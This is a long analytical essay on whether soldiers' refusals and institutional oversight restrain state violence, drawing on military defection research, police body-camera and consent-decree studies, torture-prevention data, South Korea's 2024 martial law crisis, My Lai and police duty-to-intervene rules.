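Selecting loyalists appears to be the most effective way for a ruler to keep an army loyal. The Philippines is among the exceptions, because an army led by selected loyalists still abandoned the ruler there in 1986. Shared guilt also seems to keep armies loyal, although Argentina's army had waged a "dirty war" against its own citizens and still gave up power in 1982, after losing the Falklands War.

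There are good reasons to doubt the table's apparent finding that parallel forces are worse than useless. A ruler who already distrusts his army is more likely to create a rival to it. The table also records only whether the army fired, but in Iran the Revolutionary Guards and Basij could do most of the shooting themselves. Where such forces crush a protest before the army is needed, the case is missing from the sample.

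Theodore McLauchlin's *Loyalty Strategies and Military Defection in Rebellion* (2010) helps explain why recruiting from a favoured ethnic group can keep soldiers loyal after pay and surveillance stop working. Rewards and punishments for individual soldiers depend on the ruler staying in power to deliver them, so they become less effective when he starts to look weak. Members of the favoured group may fight on even then, because they fear what his successors would do to them. But favouring one group gives soldiers outside it more reason to leave.

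Albrecht warns against relying too heavily on identity to explain loyalty. Sunni conscripts served in Assad's army through the early months of the uprising, and most left only when their commanders could no longer watch them closely. Both accounts may be right about Syria, with selection keeping the generals loyal and surveillance keeping the conscripts from leaving.

In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin found that parallel forces make a coup attempt less likely to succeed, but that creating a new force can provoke an attempt because officers resent losing their position. That resentment could also affect whether soldiers fire on a crowd, though her study was about coups. Croissant and colleagues suspect that such resentment contributed to the Egyptian army's move against President Hosni Mubarak in 2011.

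Protesters have less control over the army's response than many scholars expected. These scholars thought soldiers would spare a broad, peaceful movement that resembled them, but Croissant and colleagues found such movements in 15 of the 19 crises where the army fired, as well as in 19 of the 21 where it defected or staged a coup.

### When the unit that refuses takes power

Soldiers who refuse to shoot still have their weapons, and the ruler they defied may no longer be able to command anyone else. In Madagascar in October 2025, after weeks of youth-led protests over water and power cuts, soldiers from the army unit CAPSAT said they would not fire on the demonstrators. They urged other forces to join them and escorted the crowds into the centre of the capital.

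Three days later, the National Assembly voted to remove President Andry Rajoelina, who had left the country. CAPSAT's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina, announced that the army was taking power, and he was sworn in as president within the week. The refusal probably saved lives, but it also made the man who led it president without an election. CAPSAT's backing had helped bring Rajoelina himself to power in 2009.

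Something similar happened more slowly in Egypt. In 2011 the army moved against Mubarak instead of crushing the protests for him. The army's governing council then took legislative powers for itself and influenced the new constitution (Neu, 2018). In July 2013 the army removed Mohamed Morsi, the elected president.

According to Neu (2021), a coup becomes more likely when a dictator who once shared power with the army builds up civilian support and starts to reduce the army's share. Mass protest then gives the officers an opportunity to replace him and protect their own position. In such a regime, officers may refuse to fire for reasons that have little to do with the crowd.

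Even armies that stepped aside without seizing power often wanted something in return. Croissant and colleagues found that in half of the countries where a loyalty shift opened the way to democracy, the military secured significant privileges during the transition. The other half were mostly communist or formerly communist countries, including East Germany, where the army had never held much political power.

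## Whether oversight reduces abuse

Refusal can do little about routine abuse, so most of the restraint has to come from oversight. Researchers can test whether oversight works because police forces keep records of complaints and uses of force, and some have introduced a new kind of scrutiny for half of their officers before the rest. In the resulting studies, oversight sometimes reduces misconduct, but much less reliably than its supporters hoped.

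### Cameras in Rialto and Washington

Body-worn cameras should deter abuse by making it more likely to be discovered. The first randomised trial ran for a year from February 2012 in Rialto, California, and included all 54 frontline officers. Each week, the researchers randomly assigned shifts to be worked with or without cameras, for totals of 489 with and 499 without. Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland report in *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* that officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without. The count included batons, pepper spray, Tasers, dog bites and firearms, but not basic holds.

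Force appeared about twice as likely without cameras. But there were only 25 incidents, and if cameras made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.9 (slightly less force without cameras) to 4.8. A second calculation, based on the number of contacts with the public, was statistically significant.

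The change from the previous year was much larger. Recorded uses of force fell from 67 to 25 and complaints from 24 to 3. But force fell on both kinds of shift, and three complaints were too few to compare between them. The same officers worked with and without cameras, so they may have carried their camera habits into the other shifts. Something else may also have changed in the department that year. Farrar was both its police chief and one of the researchers, and the trial had no comparison town without cameras.

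Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock avoided some of these problems in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* by randomising officers instead of shifts. They assigned cameras to 1,189 officers in Washington, DC, left 1,035 without, and followed both groups for at least seven months. Officers assigned cameras recorded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others, so most officers had kept to their assigned group.

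Cameras made no detectable difference to use of force or complaints. Officers who wore them used force slightly more often, by 74 incidents per 1,000 officers a year, with a margin of error of about 170. They also drew slightly more complaints, but both differences could easily be due to chance. The results were similar in all seven police districts, even though officers used force much more often in some districts than in others.

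Yokum and colleagues looked for reasons they might have missed a real effect. On about a third of calls, officers with and without cameras went to the same scene, so the cameras could have restrained both groups. But neither group's record changed after the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones might already have been restraining officers, but the cameras also made no difference at night, when fewer people are filming.

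### Why the trials disagree

Other trials have also had mixed results. In a Las Vegas trial of more than 400 officers, run by the research organisation CNA (2017), those with cameras drew significantly fewer complaints and filed fewer reports of using force. *From Weapons to Events* (2026), a paper on using artificial intelligence to analyse police video, cites a London trial in which teams that wore cameras had 33% fewer allegations per officer. But CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, a US Justice Department guide to research on crime programmes, rates an Australian camera scheme as having negative effects on both force and complaints, which seems to mean that both increased.

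Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) pooled 30 studies in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a Campbell Collaboration systematic review. Cameras reduced complaints by about 17%, with a confidence interval from just under 1% to 30%. The estimated reduction in use of force was 7%, but the interval ran from a 20% reduction to an 8% increase.

Complaints may fall because officers behave better on camera or because people drop complaints that the footage would contradict, so a fall is not clear evidence of less abuse. Surveys cited by Lum and colleagues suggest that many officers like cameras because they expect protection from frivolous complaints.

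Lum and colleagues found signs that cameras reduce force more where departments give officers little choice about when to record. That would make sense, since an officer who can switch off the camera can avoid recording evidence against himself. Washington doesn't fit this explanation well, because its officers had to start recording as soon as a call came in and almost always did.

The difference between how officers behave on and off camera can also disappear if their on-camera habits spread. After a trial at several sites, Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues named this idea in *Contagious Accountability* (2016). Oregon Knowledge Bank, which summarises policing research, reports that the cameras' effects carried over to shifts without them. But this spillover cannot explain the results in Washington, where neither group improved.

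A more likely problem is that an abuse can be recorded without anyone seeing it. At 665 videos per officer a year, averaging just over 11 minutes each, Washington's cameras produced about 122 hours of video per officer and roughly 145,000 hours in total. Watching it all would take about 80 people working full-time. If supervisors watch a video only after a complaint, the camera may help a prisoner who complains to prove the case, but it does little to expose the abuse of one who is too frightened to complain.

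Software could search the footage instead, but *From Weapons to Events* describes a system that two American police departments routinely used to analyse camera audio before anyone had assessed the system's accuracy.

### Chicago officers and their complaint records

Evidence from Chicago suggests that officers change their conduct when they expect it to have consequences. In *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, Ba and Rivera (2019) studied what happened when police union memos prompted officers to monitor themselves more carefully. Serious complaints fell significantly, while crime and the officers' work effort did not change.

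Rivera's *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023), which summarises a later version of the research, explains that the increases in oversight followed two unexpected court rulings that the public hardly noticed. Civilians therefore had little reason to change how often they complained, so the fall in complaints is better evidence that officers changed their behaviour than the same fall would be in a camera trial. The research appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in January 2026, according to Ba's website.

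The officers with the worst records may be the hardest to deter. Ba, Rim and Rivera (2024), in *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*, examined two events that opened Chicago officers' complaint records to the public. Afterwards, officers made fewer arrests that ended without a conviction. Officers with a lot of misconduct on their records changed less than those with little, even though they had been 31% more likely than officers with none to make arrests that ended in a "not guilty" verdict. An officer who has collected complaints for years without punishment has some reason to think publicity will not hurt him either.

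Investigating individual officers seems to reduce misconduct in Chicago, at least briefly. *Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022) uses the city's nearly random assignment of complaints to supervising investigators. Some investigators were better at obtaining the sworn statements needed to open a full investigation, and officers whose cases went to them drew fewer new complaints during the first three months. Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach, whose work is listed in Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, found that when investigators upheld an allegation, the officer's later misconduct fell. They found no sign that this was because the officer had moved to desk duty or stopped doing his job.

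Mikdash (2023) studied discipline inside a police department and found no such effect. Officers used force as often after an upheld allegation as before, even when they were suspended. The studies measured different things, and an officer can attract fewer complaints by being more polite without using less force. Punishment may also deter an officer's colleagues more than it changes the punished officer, and a study that follows only punished officers would not measure that deterrence.

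### Investigating a whole department

The federal government can also oversee city police. After Los Angeles officers were filmed beating Rodney King in 1991 and their acquittal led to riots, Congress allowed the Justice Department to investigate police departments for a "pattern or practice" of violating people's rights. If investigators find one, the Justice Department and the city may negotiate a consent decree, a reform agreement that a federal judge enforces, usually with an independent monitor. Of the 73 investigations that Devi and Fryer (2020) count in *Policing the Police*, 25 found no such pattern.

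In *Consent decrees can reduce the number of police-related killings*, Goh tested whether federal intervention in police departments reduces killings by police. The data covered more than 900 departments from 2000 to 2016, 36 of which had experienced some federal intervention. Because official counts were incomplete, Goh took death counts from Fatal Encounters, a database compiled from public records, press reports and volunteers' research. According to Goh's summary for the LSE (2020), investigations were linked to 27% fewer deaths. Consent decrees with court-appointed monitors were linked to a 29% reduction, but decrees without monitors were not linked to a significant change.

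Part of this fall might have happened anyway. Suppose a city's police kill four people in a typical year but eight in an unusually bad one, and federal investigators arrive after the bad year. Deaths will probably fall back towards four whatever the investigators do. This is a weaker explanation for the difference between decrees with and without monitors, since both kinds followed serious trouble. Monitors may have helped because they kept checking after the city had signed the decree. But the sample of 36 departments is small, and the cities where judges appoint monitors may differ from the others in other ways.

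A judge and a monitor oversee Chicago's consent decree, but the Manhattan Institute's *Is the Chicago Consent Decree Working?* found no appreciable effect on police conduct or on the public's view of the department. The institute is a conservative think tank, and it published the report while the city was still carrying out the decree.

Critics of federal investigations worry more about their effect on crime than about whether they improve police behaviour. Devi and Fryer studied 27 investigations in large cities, comparing each city with a weighted average of similar cities that had no investigation. They separately analysed five investigations that followed a widely publicised police killing of a Black civilian. The table shows the estimated change over the two years after an investigation began.

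| Investigations | Homicides per 100,000 people | All serious crimes per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 22 without a widely publicised killing | 6 fewer | 750 fewer |
| 5 after a widely publicised killing | 21 more | 1,192 more |

Devi and Fryer attribute 893 additional homicides in those five cities to the investigations. By their count, police there fatally shot about 12 Black people a year, so even if the investigations ended all such shootings, it would take about 75 years to save as many lives. They think homicides rose because officers did less ordinary police work. In Chicago, officers recorded 1,132 contacts with civilians the day before the investigation began and 359 three weeks later.

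If the estimate is right, scrutiny of the police can lead to many deaths. But in each of the five cities, the investigation came at almost the same time as public outrage over a killing, and either could have led officers to stop work. Devi and Fryer reply that crime did not jump in cities with a notorious killing and no investigation. Those cities may be a poor comparison, though, because perhaps only the worst scandals both enrage the public and bring in federal investigators.

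Ba and Rivera's work in Chicago supports this objection. After a major scandal, officers made fewer stops and used less force, and crime rose. After the quiet court rulings, officers faced more oversight but worked as before, and crime did not rise. But *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?* (Campbell, 2025) found no detectable effect on public safety in Seattle, where officers immediately made far fewer stops in minority neighbourhoods when a federal investigation began in 2011. Many of the abandoned stops had apparently done little to prevent crime.

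Devi and Fryer's table is also more favorable to oversight than their headline result. Crime was lower on average after 22 of the 27 investigations. These figures don't show whether officers became less abusive, because the study measured crime.

### Preventing torture and state killing

Police departments in democracies record much of what they do, but governments that torture prisoners usually hide it. Researchers also cannot randomly choose which prisons receive inspectors, so they compare countries or follow them over time. This makes it harder to tell whether oversight reduced abuse or a more humane government both reduced abuse and introduced oversight.

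Richard Carver and Lisa Handley made the most detailed comparison in *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016). With researchers in 16 countries, they traced law, practice and the amount of torture over three decades. Of the four kinds of preventive measure they compared, detention safeguards had the strongest association with less torture. These safeguards include holding people only in official places, telling their families promptly, and giving them early access to a lawyer and a doctor. Prosecuting torturers came next, followed by independent monitoring of places of detention. Complaints procedures had no measurable effect.

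Practice mattered more than law. Many countries had good legal safeguards that police ignored, especially in the first hours after an arrest, when the risk of torture is highest. Timing also helps explain the order of the four. A lawyer in the interrogation room can prevent a beating, while a complaints office depends on the prisoner to complain when he may still be held by the people he accuses.

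In a larger study, *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries*, Hunjoon Kim and Kathryn Sikkink (2010) collected data on 100 countries that had moved towards democracy or emerged from conflict. Repression was lower in countries that had prosecuted officials for human rights violations, and prosecutions in neighbouring countries seemed to help too. Truth commissions expose abuses without punishing anyone, so Kim and Sikkink compared them with prosecutions to separate the effect of punishment from that of publicity. They concluded that both contributed to the lower repression.

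A government usually has to control its army before it can put officers on trial. Argentina could try its generals in 1985 partly because defeat in the Falklands had discredited them. A country where the army has lost that much power might have less torture even without trials. Kim and Sikkink statistically accounted for democracy, civil war and other influences, but nobody has a good measure of how much power an army has lost.

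In *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons studied deliberate killings of civilians by governments and rebel groups in countries with a history of civil war. Governments that had joined the court tended to kill fewer civilians. The court also seemed to restrain rebels who wanted recognition as a legitimate political movement, but not other rebels. It has convicted very few people, but Jo and Simmons argue that it can still deter killings by encouraging domestic prosecutions and damaging leaders' reputations. If so, it would have little influence on a leader who controls his country's prosecutors and doesn't care what other governments think.

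Governments may also join the court because they do not intend to commit atrocities. Jo and Simmons tried to correct for this, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why governments join.

Daniel Hill and Zachary Jones (2014) tested the field's explanations more strictly in *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*. A factor can have a statistically significant link with repression and still be almost useless for predicting it, so they fitted models to part of the data and checked how much each factor improved predictions for the countries and years left out. Most of the popular explanations added little. Civil war was a strong predictor, and so were some features of domestic legal systems, including judicial independence.

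Independent courts predict less repression, which is encouraging for supporters of formal oversight because Madison's case depends on judges whom the ruler cannot dismiss. Democracy also predicts less repression, but partly because some measures of democracy count whether a government imprisons its opponents, which is itself a form of repression. These findings do not establish that courts cause the reduction. Independent courts may restrain a government, or they may survive only under governments that already restrain themselves.

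### Torture that leaves no marks

All these studies depend on somebody detecting the abuse. Darius Rejali's *Torture and Democracy* (2007) suggests that this may be harder in some places than in others. Rejali traced the history of torture techniques and found that democracies had long used many "clean" methods, meaning ones that leave no lasting marks, such as electric shocks, forced standing, sleep deprivation and some uses of water. As international human rights monitoring grew in the later twentieth century, these methods also spread to authoritarian states.

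He attributes this to torturers adapting to whoever is watching. A prisoner can show burns or broken fingers to a judge, a journalist or a visiting doctor, but if he has been kept standing for two days, he has only his word against that of the police. Officers who fear exposure but still want a confession therefore have a reason to choose methods that leave no marks.

Monitoring can make torture appear to fall when police have only switched to methods that leave no marks. Suppose police torture 100 prisoners a year and leave marks on 60 of them. Monitors confirm half of the cases with marks and one in twenty of those without, so they record 32 cases. Once the monitors start visiting every month, the police switch to these methods for 40 of the 60. Now 20 prisoners have marks and 80 do not, so the monitors record 14 cases. Recorded torture has fallen by more than half, although the police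 still torture 100 prisoners a year.

Monitoring can also make torture appear to increase. If monitors get better at recognising clean torture, they will record more cases even if the police torture fewer people. A country that opens its prisons to inspection may therefore look worse for several years than one that does not.

Monitors may still do some good if Rejali is right. Some officers may stop torturing because they cannot do it discreetly, and clean methods can spare prisoners some permanent injuries, though many cause lasting psychological harm. But his argument means that a fall in confirmed injuries is weak evidence by itself that torture has declined. Carver and Handley's safeguards are less vulnerable to this problem, because a lawyer who sits through the interrogation can see abuse that leaves no marks.

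Police statistics have a milder version of the same weakness. The Rialto and Washington trials both relied on officers to report their own use of force. Ariel and colleagues cite an estimate that police use force about twice as often as official reports suggest, with low-level force the most likely to go unreported. In Washington, Yokum and colleagues thought it implausible that cameras had greatly reduced unreported force while leaving reported force unchanged.

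### Oversight withdrawn

Oversight also has to continue when governments change. In the United States, consent decrees depend heavily on the Justice Department's willingness to bring cases. The first Trump administration opened only one pattern-or-practice investigation, into the police in Springfield, Massachusetts, according to Sahan Journal. The Biden administration opened many more, but some were unfinished when Trump returned to office in January 2025. The Marshall Project (2025) counted eight agencies, including the police in Memphis and Phoenix, where the Justice Department had found violations but had not reached a consent decree.

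In April 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to review every existing consent decree within 60 days and to change or end those that "unduly impede" law enforcement. The following month the department moved to drop investigations in several cities and to abandon its agreements with Louisville and Minneapolis, which had followed the police killings of Breonna Taylor and George Floyd (*When Oversight Ends*, NU Political Review, 2025). Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's civil rights division, argued that consent decrees take away "local control of policing from communities where it belongs".

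Minneapolis and Louisville had signed agreements with the Justice Department, but federal judges had not yet approved them. The Minneapolis judge dismissed the case within days of the department's request, and the Louisville judge dismissed his at the end of 2025. The president could not cancel Minneapolis's separate court-enforced agreement with Minnesota's human rights department, so it remained in force. Louisville's mayor promised to carry out reforms with a monitor chosen by the city, but a city can dismiss a monitor it hired more easily than one who reports to a federal judge.

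Dhillon has a point about elected local government, and the evidence that decrees work is limited. But local control had also failed in some of these cities, which is why federal investigators came. If Goh's estimate is roughly right, the most valuable part of a decree is the monitor, who keeps checking after public attention fades. The cities without decrees have lost the chance to have a monitor.

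The police did not withdraw this oversight themselves, but the Pentagon did cut back oversight of itself. In 2022, after a series of American air strikes killed civilians, the Biden administration adopted a plan to prevent such deaths, investigate them better and learn from mistakes. The plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, whose specialists advised commanders and studied past strikes. In early 2025 the Defense Department under Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to close both the centre and the office in charge of the plan. Hegseth also dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers to act as roadblocks.

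Congress had written the centre into law, so Hegseth could not abolish it without new legislation. He could still move its staff and give it little work. With fewer investigators, the Pentagon would also confirm fewer civilian deaths, so its figures could improve even if its strikes became more dangerous to civilians.

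## Whether either check works without the other

The third view is that it is a mistake to choose between the two checks, because each depends partly on the other. Investigators can examine only the killings they hear about, and they often hear from a soldier or officer who was there and refused to join in. Refusal depends on oversight in turn, because a soldier is more likely to say no if he has been taught which orders to refuse and expects protection afterwards.

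### How armies produce soldiers who refuse

Mark Osiel takes roughly this position in *Obeying Orders* (1999). He argues that lawyers pay too much attention to openly criminal orders. Atrocities also begin when troops get out of control, when commanders brutalise recruits to make them aggressive, or when officers signal, without ordering anything, that they will not look closely at what their troops do. In most of these cases a soldier has no order to refuse.

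Osiel puts more trust in what an army does beforehand. It can train soldiers in judgement, have lawyers help commanders write the rules for opening fire, and encourage a professional pride that makes killing prisoners shameful. He would also make the law stricter, so that courts excused a soldier who obeyed an unlawful order only if he had reasonably believed it was lawful. Osiel argues that modern armies already expect small units to interpret their orders and show initiative, in reply to Huntington, who thought an army needed instant obedience. This is a good answer for a patrol leader with an hour to plan, but a weaker one for a soldier with two seconds to decide whether to fire.

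*The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, examined where restraint comes from in several armies and armed groups, including the Australian and Philippine armies and Colombia's FARC guerrillas. A 2004 Red Cross study had advised teaching fighters the rules instead of appealing to their values. The 2018 researchers concluded that the law has more influence on fighters who also think killing prisoners is beneath them. Soldiers pick up such attitudes from comrades and sergeants as well as from lectures, so a unit's marching songs and initiation rites can undo what its legal instructors teach. Much of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys, and soldiers may describe themselves as more restrained than they are.

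If institutions produce refusal, a ruler who controls those institutions can also reduce it. Suppose oversight and refusal each fail in one crackdown in five. If the failures are independent, both fail in one crackdown in 25. But if the same ruler dismisses the military lawyers, packs the courts and promotes obedient officers, both could fail in as many as one in five.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tested both checks when he declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. He called his opponents, who controlled the National Assembly, "anti-state" forces. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of all the Assembly's members demand it, so 151 of the 300 members had to reach the chamber and vote to lift it before soldiers could stop them.

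The times in the table come from Korean press reports and later testimony, and some are approximate.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:27 pm | Yoon declares martial law on live television. |
| From 10:50 pm | Special forces ask to fly helicopters to the Assembly. An operations officer at the Capital Defense Command, Colonel Kim Mun-sang, withholds clearance because nobody will tell him what the flights are for. |
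| About 11:25 pm | The army chief issues a decree that bans all political activity, including the Assembly's. Police are blocking the gates, and lawmakers climb the fences. |
| 11:48 pm | The first helicopters land, about 40 minutes late. |
| About 12:30 am | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building. Staff hold them back with furniture and fire extinguishers. |
| 1:01 am | All 190 lawmakers present, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, vote to end martial law. |
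| From about 1:10 am | Soldiers begin to leave the building. |
| About 4:30 am | Yoon announces that he will lift martial law, and the Cabinet approves. |

Yoon's senior commanders obeyed the order to deploy. The refusals came later, from lower in the chain of command, and most were quiet. The special forces commander, Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, testified that Yoon called him at about half past twelve and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, because the lawmakers did not yet have a quorum. Kwak said he thought this was plainly illegal and stopped his men from going further. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his commander ordered him to bring lawmakers out. He asked the commander to reconsider, and told troops still on their way not to cross the bridge to the Assembly.

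Other officers had orders to seize servers from the election commission. Military lawyers objected, and some of the men sent waited at rest areas or ate noodles in a convenience store. This fits Osiel's account, since these officers did not have to work out the law alone.

South Korean officers also had reason to expect punishment if the plan failed. In the 1990s the country's courts had convicted two former presidents, both ex-generals, over their 1979 coup and the killings at Kwangju in 1980. Nobody knows how many officers thought of those trials that night, but they knew obeying a president might not protect them.

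The vote would probably have failed if the troops had followed orders. The lawmakers had 39 votes to spare, so the soldiers would have had to keep out or remove 40 of them. The soldiers broke in only half an hour before the vote. If Colonel Kim had cleared the helicopters at once, the soldiers might have broken in before midnight, when many lawmakers were still trying to get through the gates.

The soldiers' slowness, however, would not have been enough without the Assembly's vote. Martial law would have remained in force, and Yoon would have had the rest of the night to find more willing commanders. After General Xu refused to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989, the Chinese leadership had more than two weeks to find others who would. According to Korean prosecutors, Yoon told a commander even after the vote that he could declare martial law a second or third time. But the vote had given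 every soldier in the building a lawful reason to leave, and anyone who obeyed Yoon after that would be defying a constitutional decision that millions had watched live.

Oversight and refusal also do not fully explain the outcome. Thousands of citizens came to the Assembly and stood in front of military vehicles, and the staff at the barricades gave the lawmakers valuable extra minutes.

### The courts after martial law

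The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December 2024, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. The judges found that his decree had no legal grounds. They also wrote that the Assembly had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their duties passively. Constitutional courts rarely credit quiet non-compliance with helping to save the constitution.

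The investigators who came to arrest Yoon in January 2025 also needed his security guards to disobey orders to block them. On 3 January the guards formed a human wall and turned the investigators away despite a judge's warrant. The investigators then warned that any guard who obstructed them could face prosecution and lose his pension. When they returned on 15 January with far more police, most of the guards stayed out of the way. The investigators had the same legal authority both times, but by the second attempt the guards had better reason to believe that someone would enforce the warrant.

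On 9 July 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court issued the first final judgment against former President Yoon Suk Yeol. It upheld a seven-year sentence for using his guards to resist arrest, denying Cabinet members their right to deliberate on martial law, and falsifying the official proclamation (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*). In February, a lower court had sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. He appealed, arguing that he had used his lawful powers. Prosecutors asked for the death penalty, according to UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence*, and the appeal court is due to rule on 26 January 2027.

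The courts have found it harder to decide what they can demand of people who fail to stop an unlawful act. Yoon's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, said he had tried to dissuade Yoon from declaring martial law. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Top court partially reverses ruling in former prime minister's martial law case* reports that the trial court held Han criminally responsible for not preventing it, because as the second most powerful person in government he had a duty to do so. The court also found he had actively taken part in the insurrection, and sentenced him to 23 years. The appeal court upheld the main convictions but disagreed that his inaction was a separate crime, and reduced the sentence to 15 years.

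In November 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back for a new decision. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that the judges ruled nine to three that prosecutors had not proved Han called a Cabinet meeting to help Yoon. They left in place findings that after the declaration he had sought ministers' signatures on a related document, discussed cutting off water and electricity to critical media outlets, falsified and destroyed the proclamation, and later lied under oath. Chief Justice Cho Hee-dae still called martial law itself a violation of the constitutional order, according to Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026). All three courts treated Yoon's decree as unlawful, but they differed over what Han had intended before it and whether failing to stop it was itself a crime.

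### A helicopter pilot at My Lai

Refusal and oversight supported each other within a few hours in Seoul, but took more than a year to do so after the killings at My Lai, in South Vietnam. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers of Charlie Company killed unarmed villagers there. The US Army later counted 347 dead, and the Vietnamese memorial lists 504.

A few soldiers refused to shoot, but this did not stop the others. Hugh Thompson, a warrant officer flying a scout helicopter overhead, landed between a group of villagers and the soldiers advancing on them, and told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they fired on the villagers. He then persuaded other pilots to fly about ten people to safety. Back at base he reported the killing to his superiors, and the commander of the operation radioed the company to stop.

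Thompson had refused, intervened and reported, but officers above him suppressed his report. The brigade commander, Colonel Oran Henderson, interviewed him and then reported that about 20 civilians had died by accident. The army gave Thompson a medal with a citation that falsely described him as rescuing a child from crossfire.

The truth came out because of another soldier, Ronald Ridenhour, who had not been at My Lai but heard about it from men who had. One of them, Michael Bernhardt, had refused to shoot. In March 1969 Ridenhour wrote to the president, the Pentagon and members of Congress. The army opened an investigation and in September charged a platoon leader, Lieutenant William Calley, with murder. Seymour Hersh, a freelance journalist, published the story in November, and a newspaper printed photographs that an army photographer had taken with his own camera.

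The army did not appoint Lieutenant General William Peers to investigate the cover-up until then. He heard testimony from about 400 witnesses and found that officers at every level from the company to the division had helped suppress the facts. The army charged 14 officers over the cover-up, but only Henderson stood trial for it, and a court-martial acquitted him. Calley was the only person convicted of any offence connected with the massacre. His court-martial rejected his defence that he had followed orders and sentenced him to life imprisonment. Calley served about three and a half years, mostly under house arrest, after President Nixon intervened and the sentence was reduced.

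My Lai supports both halves of the third view. Without Thompson, Bernhardt and Ridenhour, the investigators would probably have had nothing to investigate. But Thompson's courage saved only a few people and led to no punishment until outsiders took over.

One prosecution in 14 gives people little reason to report. The expected penalty in Feaver's model is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance of punishment, as if the two were independent. But they are connected if witnesses report only when they think it will achieve something. Suppose, with invented figures, that a witness who reports loses 10 points in friendships and promotion, and values seeing the culprit punished at 25 points. He reports only if he thinks the chance of punishment is above 40%. An army that punishes 30% of reported cases will then get no reports from such witnesses and punish nobody. If it punished 50%, they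 would all report, and it would punish half of the abuses they saw.

### Police officers who stand by

Police officers in the United States have a legal duty to do what Thompson did. Since the 1970s, federal courts have held that an officer who watches a colleague use excessive force, and has a realistic chance to stop it, can be liable himself. Many police departments have also made intervening a duty under their own rules, as Minneapolis did in 2016.

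Four years later, Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin knelt on George Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes. Of the three other officers at the scene, Tou Thao held back bystanders, while J. Alexander Kueng and Thomas Lane helped hold Floyd down. Lane asked twice whether they should roll Floyd onto his side, and Chauvin said no. Lane and Kueng were in their first week as full officers, and Chauvin had trained Kueng. Challenging a trainer is risky for a new officer because the trainer can affect whether he keeps his job.

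In February 2022 a federal jury convicted officers Thao, Kueng and Lane of depriving George Floyd of medical care. It also convicted Thao and Kueng of failing to intervene, a charge Lane did not face. Their federal sentences ran from two and a half to three and a half years, and all three were also convicted in state court. These convictions make it riskier for an officer to stand by, but they depended on a recording that a teenager in the crowd, Darnella Frazier, made on her phone. The police department's first statement had described Floyd's death as a medical incident and had not mentioned the kneeling.

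Officers have often had more to fear from intervening than from standing by. In 2006 Cariol Horne, a police officer in Buffalo, New York, pulled a colleague's arm from the neck of a handcuffed man. The city fired her in 2008, shortly before she qualified for a full pension, which gave other officers a reason not to intervene. In 2020 Buffalo passed a law named after her that requires officers to intervene and protects those who do, and in 2021 a judge restored her pension.

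Peer-intervention training is meant to make stepping in a normal part of the job. The New Orleans police introduced a programme called Ethical Policing Is Courageous (EPIC) in 2016, with advice from the psychologist Ervin Staub. Georgetown University's law school later adapted it for other departments as Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE). Officers practise intervening, from asking a quiet question to physically pulling a colleague away, and learn to see being stopped as a favour that may save their careers. Supervisors take the course too, so a new officer has some reason to hope that his trainer will listen.

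The evidence that the training works is thin. Supporters cite improvements in New Orleans, but a federal consent decree changed supervision, discipline and the rules on force there at the same time. Evaluations of such courses mostly measure how willing or confident officers say they feel about intervening, which tends to improve after training. That is encouraging, but officers may not act as they expect to. Everyone whom Milgram asked to predict his own behaviour expected to defy the experimenter, yet many of the people who took part in the experiment obeyed.

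Measuring what officers do is much harder. Suppose a department has 20 incidents a year in which a colleague could step in, and trains half of its officers. If training doubles the rate of intervention from 20% to 40%, trained officers will intervene in about four of their ten incidents and untrained officers in about two of theirs. Chance could easily produce that difference. Successful interventions may also go unrecorded, because if a sergeant taps an officer's shoulder before he throws a punch, there is no report for a researcher to count. A trial across many departments, with reviewers watching body-camera video for interventions, could give a clearer answer.

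### Lawmakers who told troops to refuse

A police officer who sees a colleague kneeling on a man's neck can usually tell that something is wrong. In 2025 American politicians began to argue about harder cases, and about who may remind soldiers of their duty to refuse. That November, six Democratic lawmakers who had all served in the military or the CIA released a 90-second video about illegal orders. It did not identify any particular order as illegal. President Trump called it "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" in a post quoted in Law&Crime's *Astounded judges force DOJ lawyer to concede that Sen. Kelly never said*. Federal prosecutors tried to indict the lawmakers, but a grand jury in Washington refused. *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth’s bid to punish Mark Kelly* (Cole, 2026) describes the refusal as a rare rebuff.

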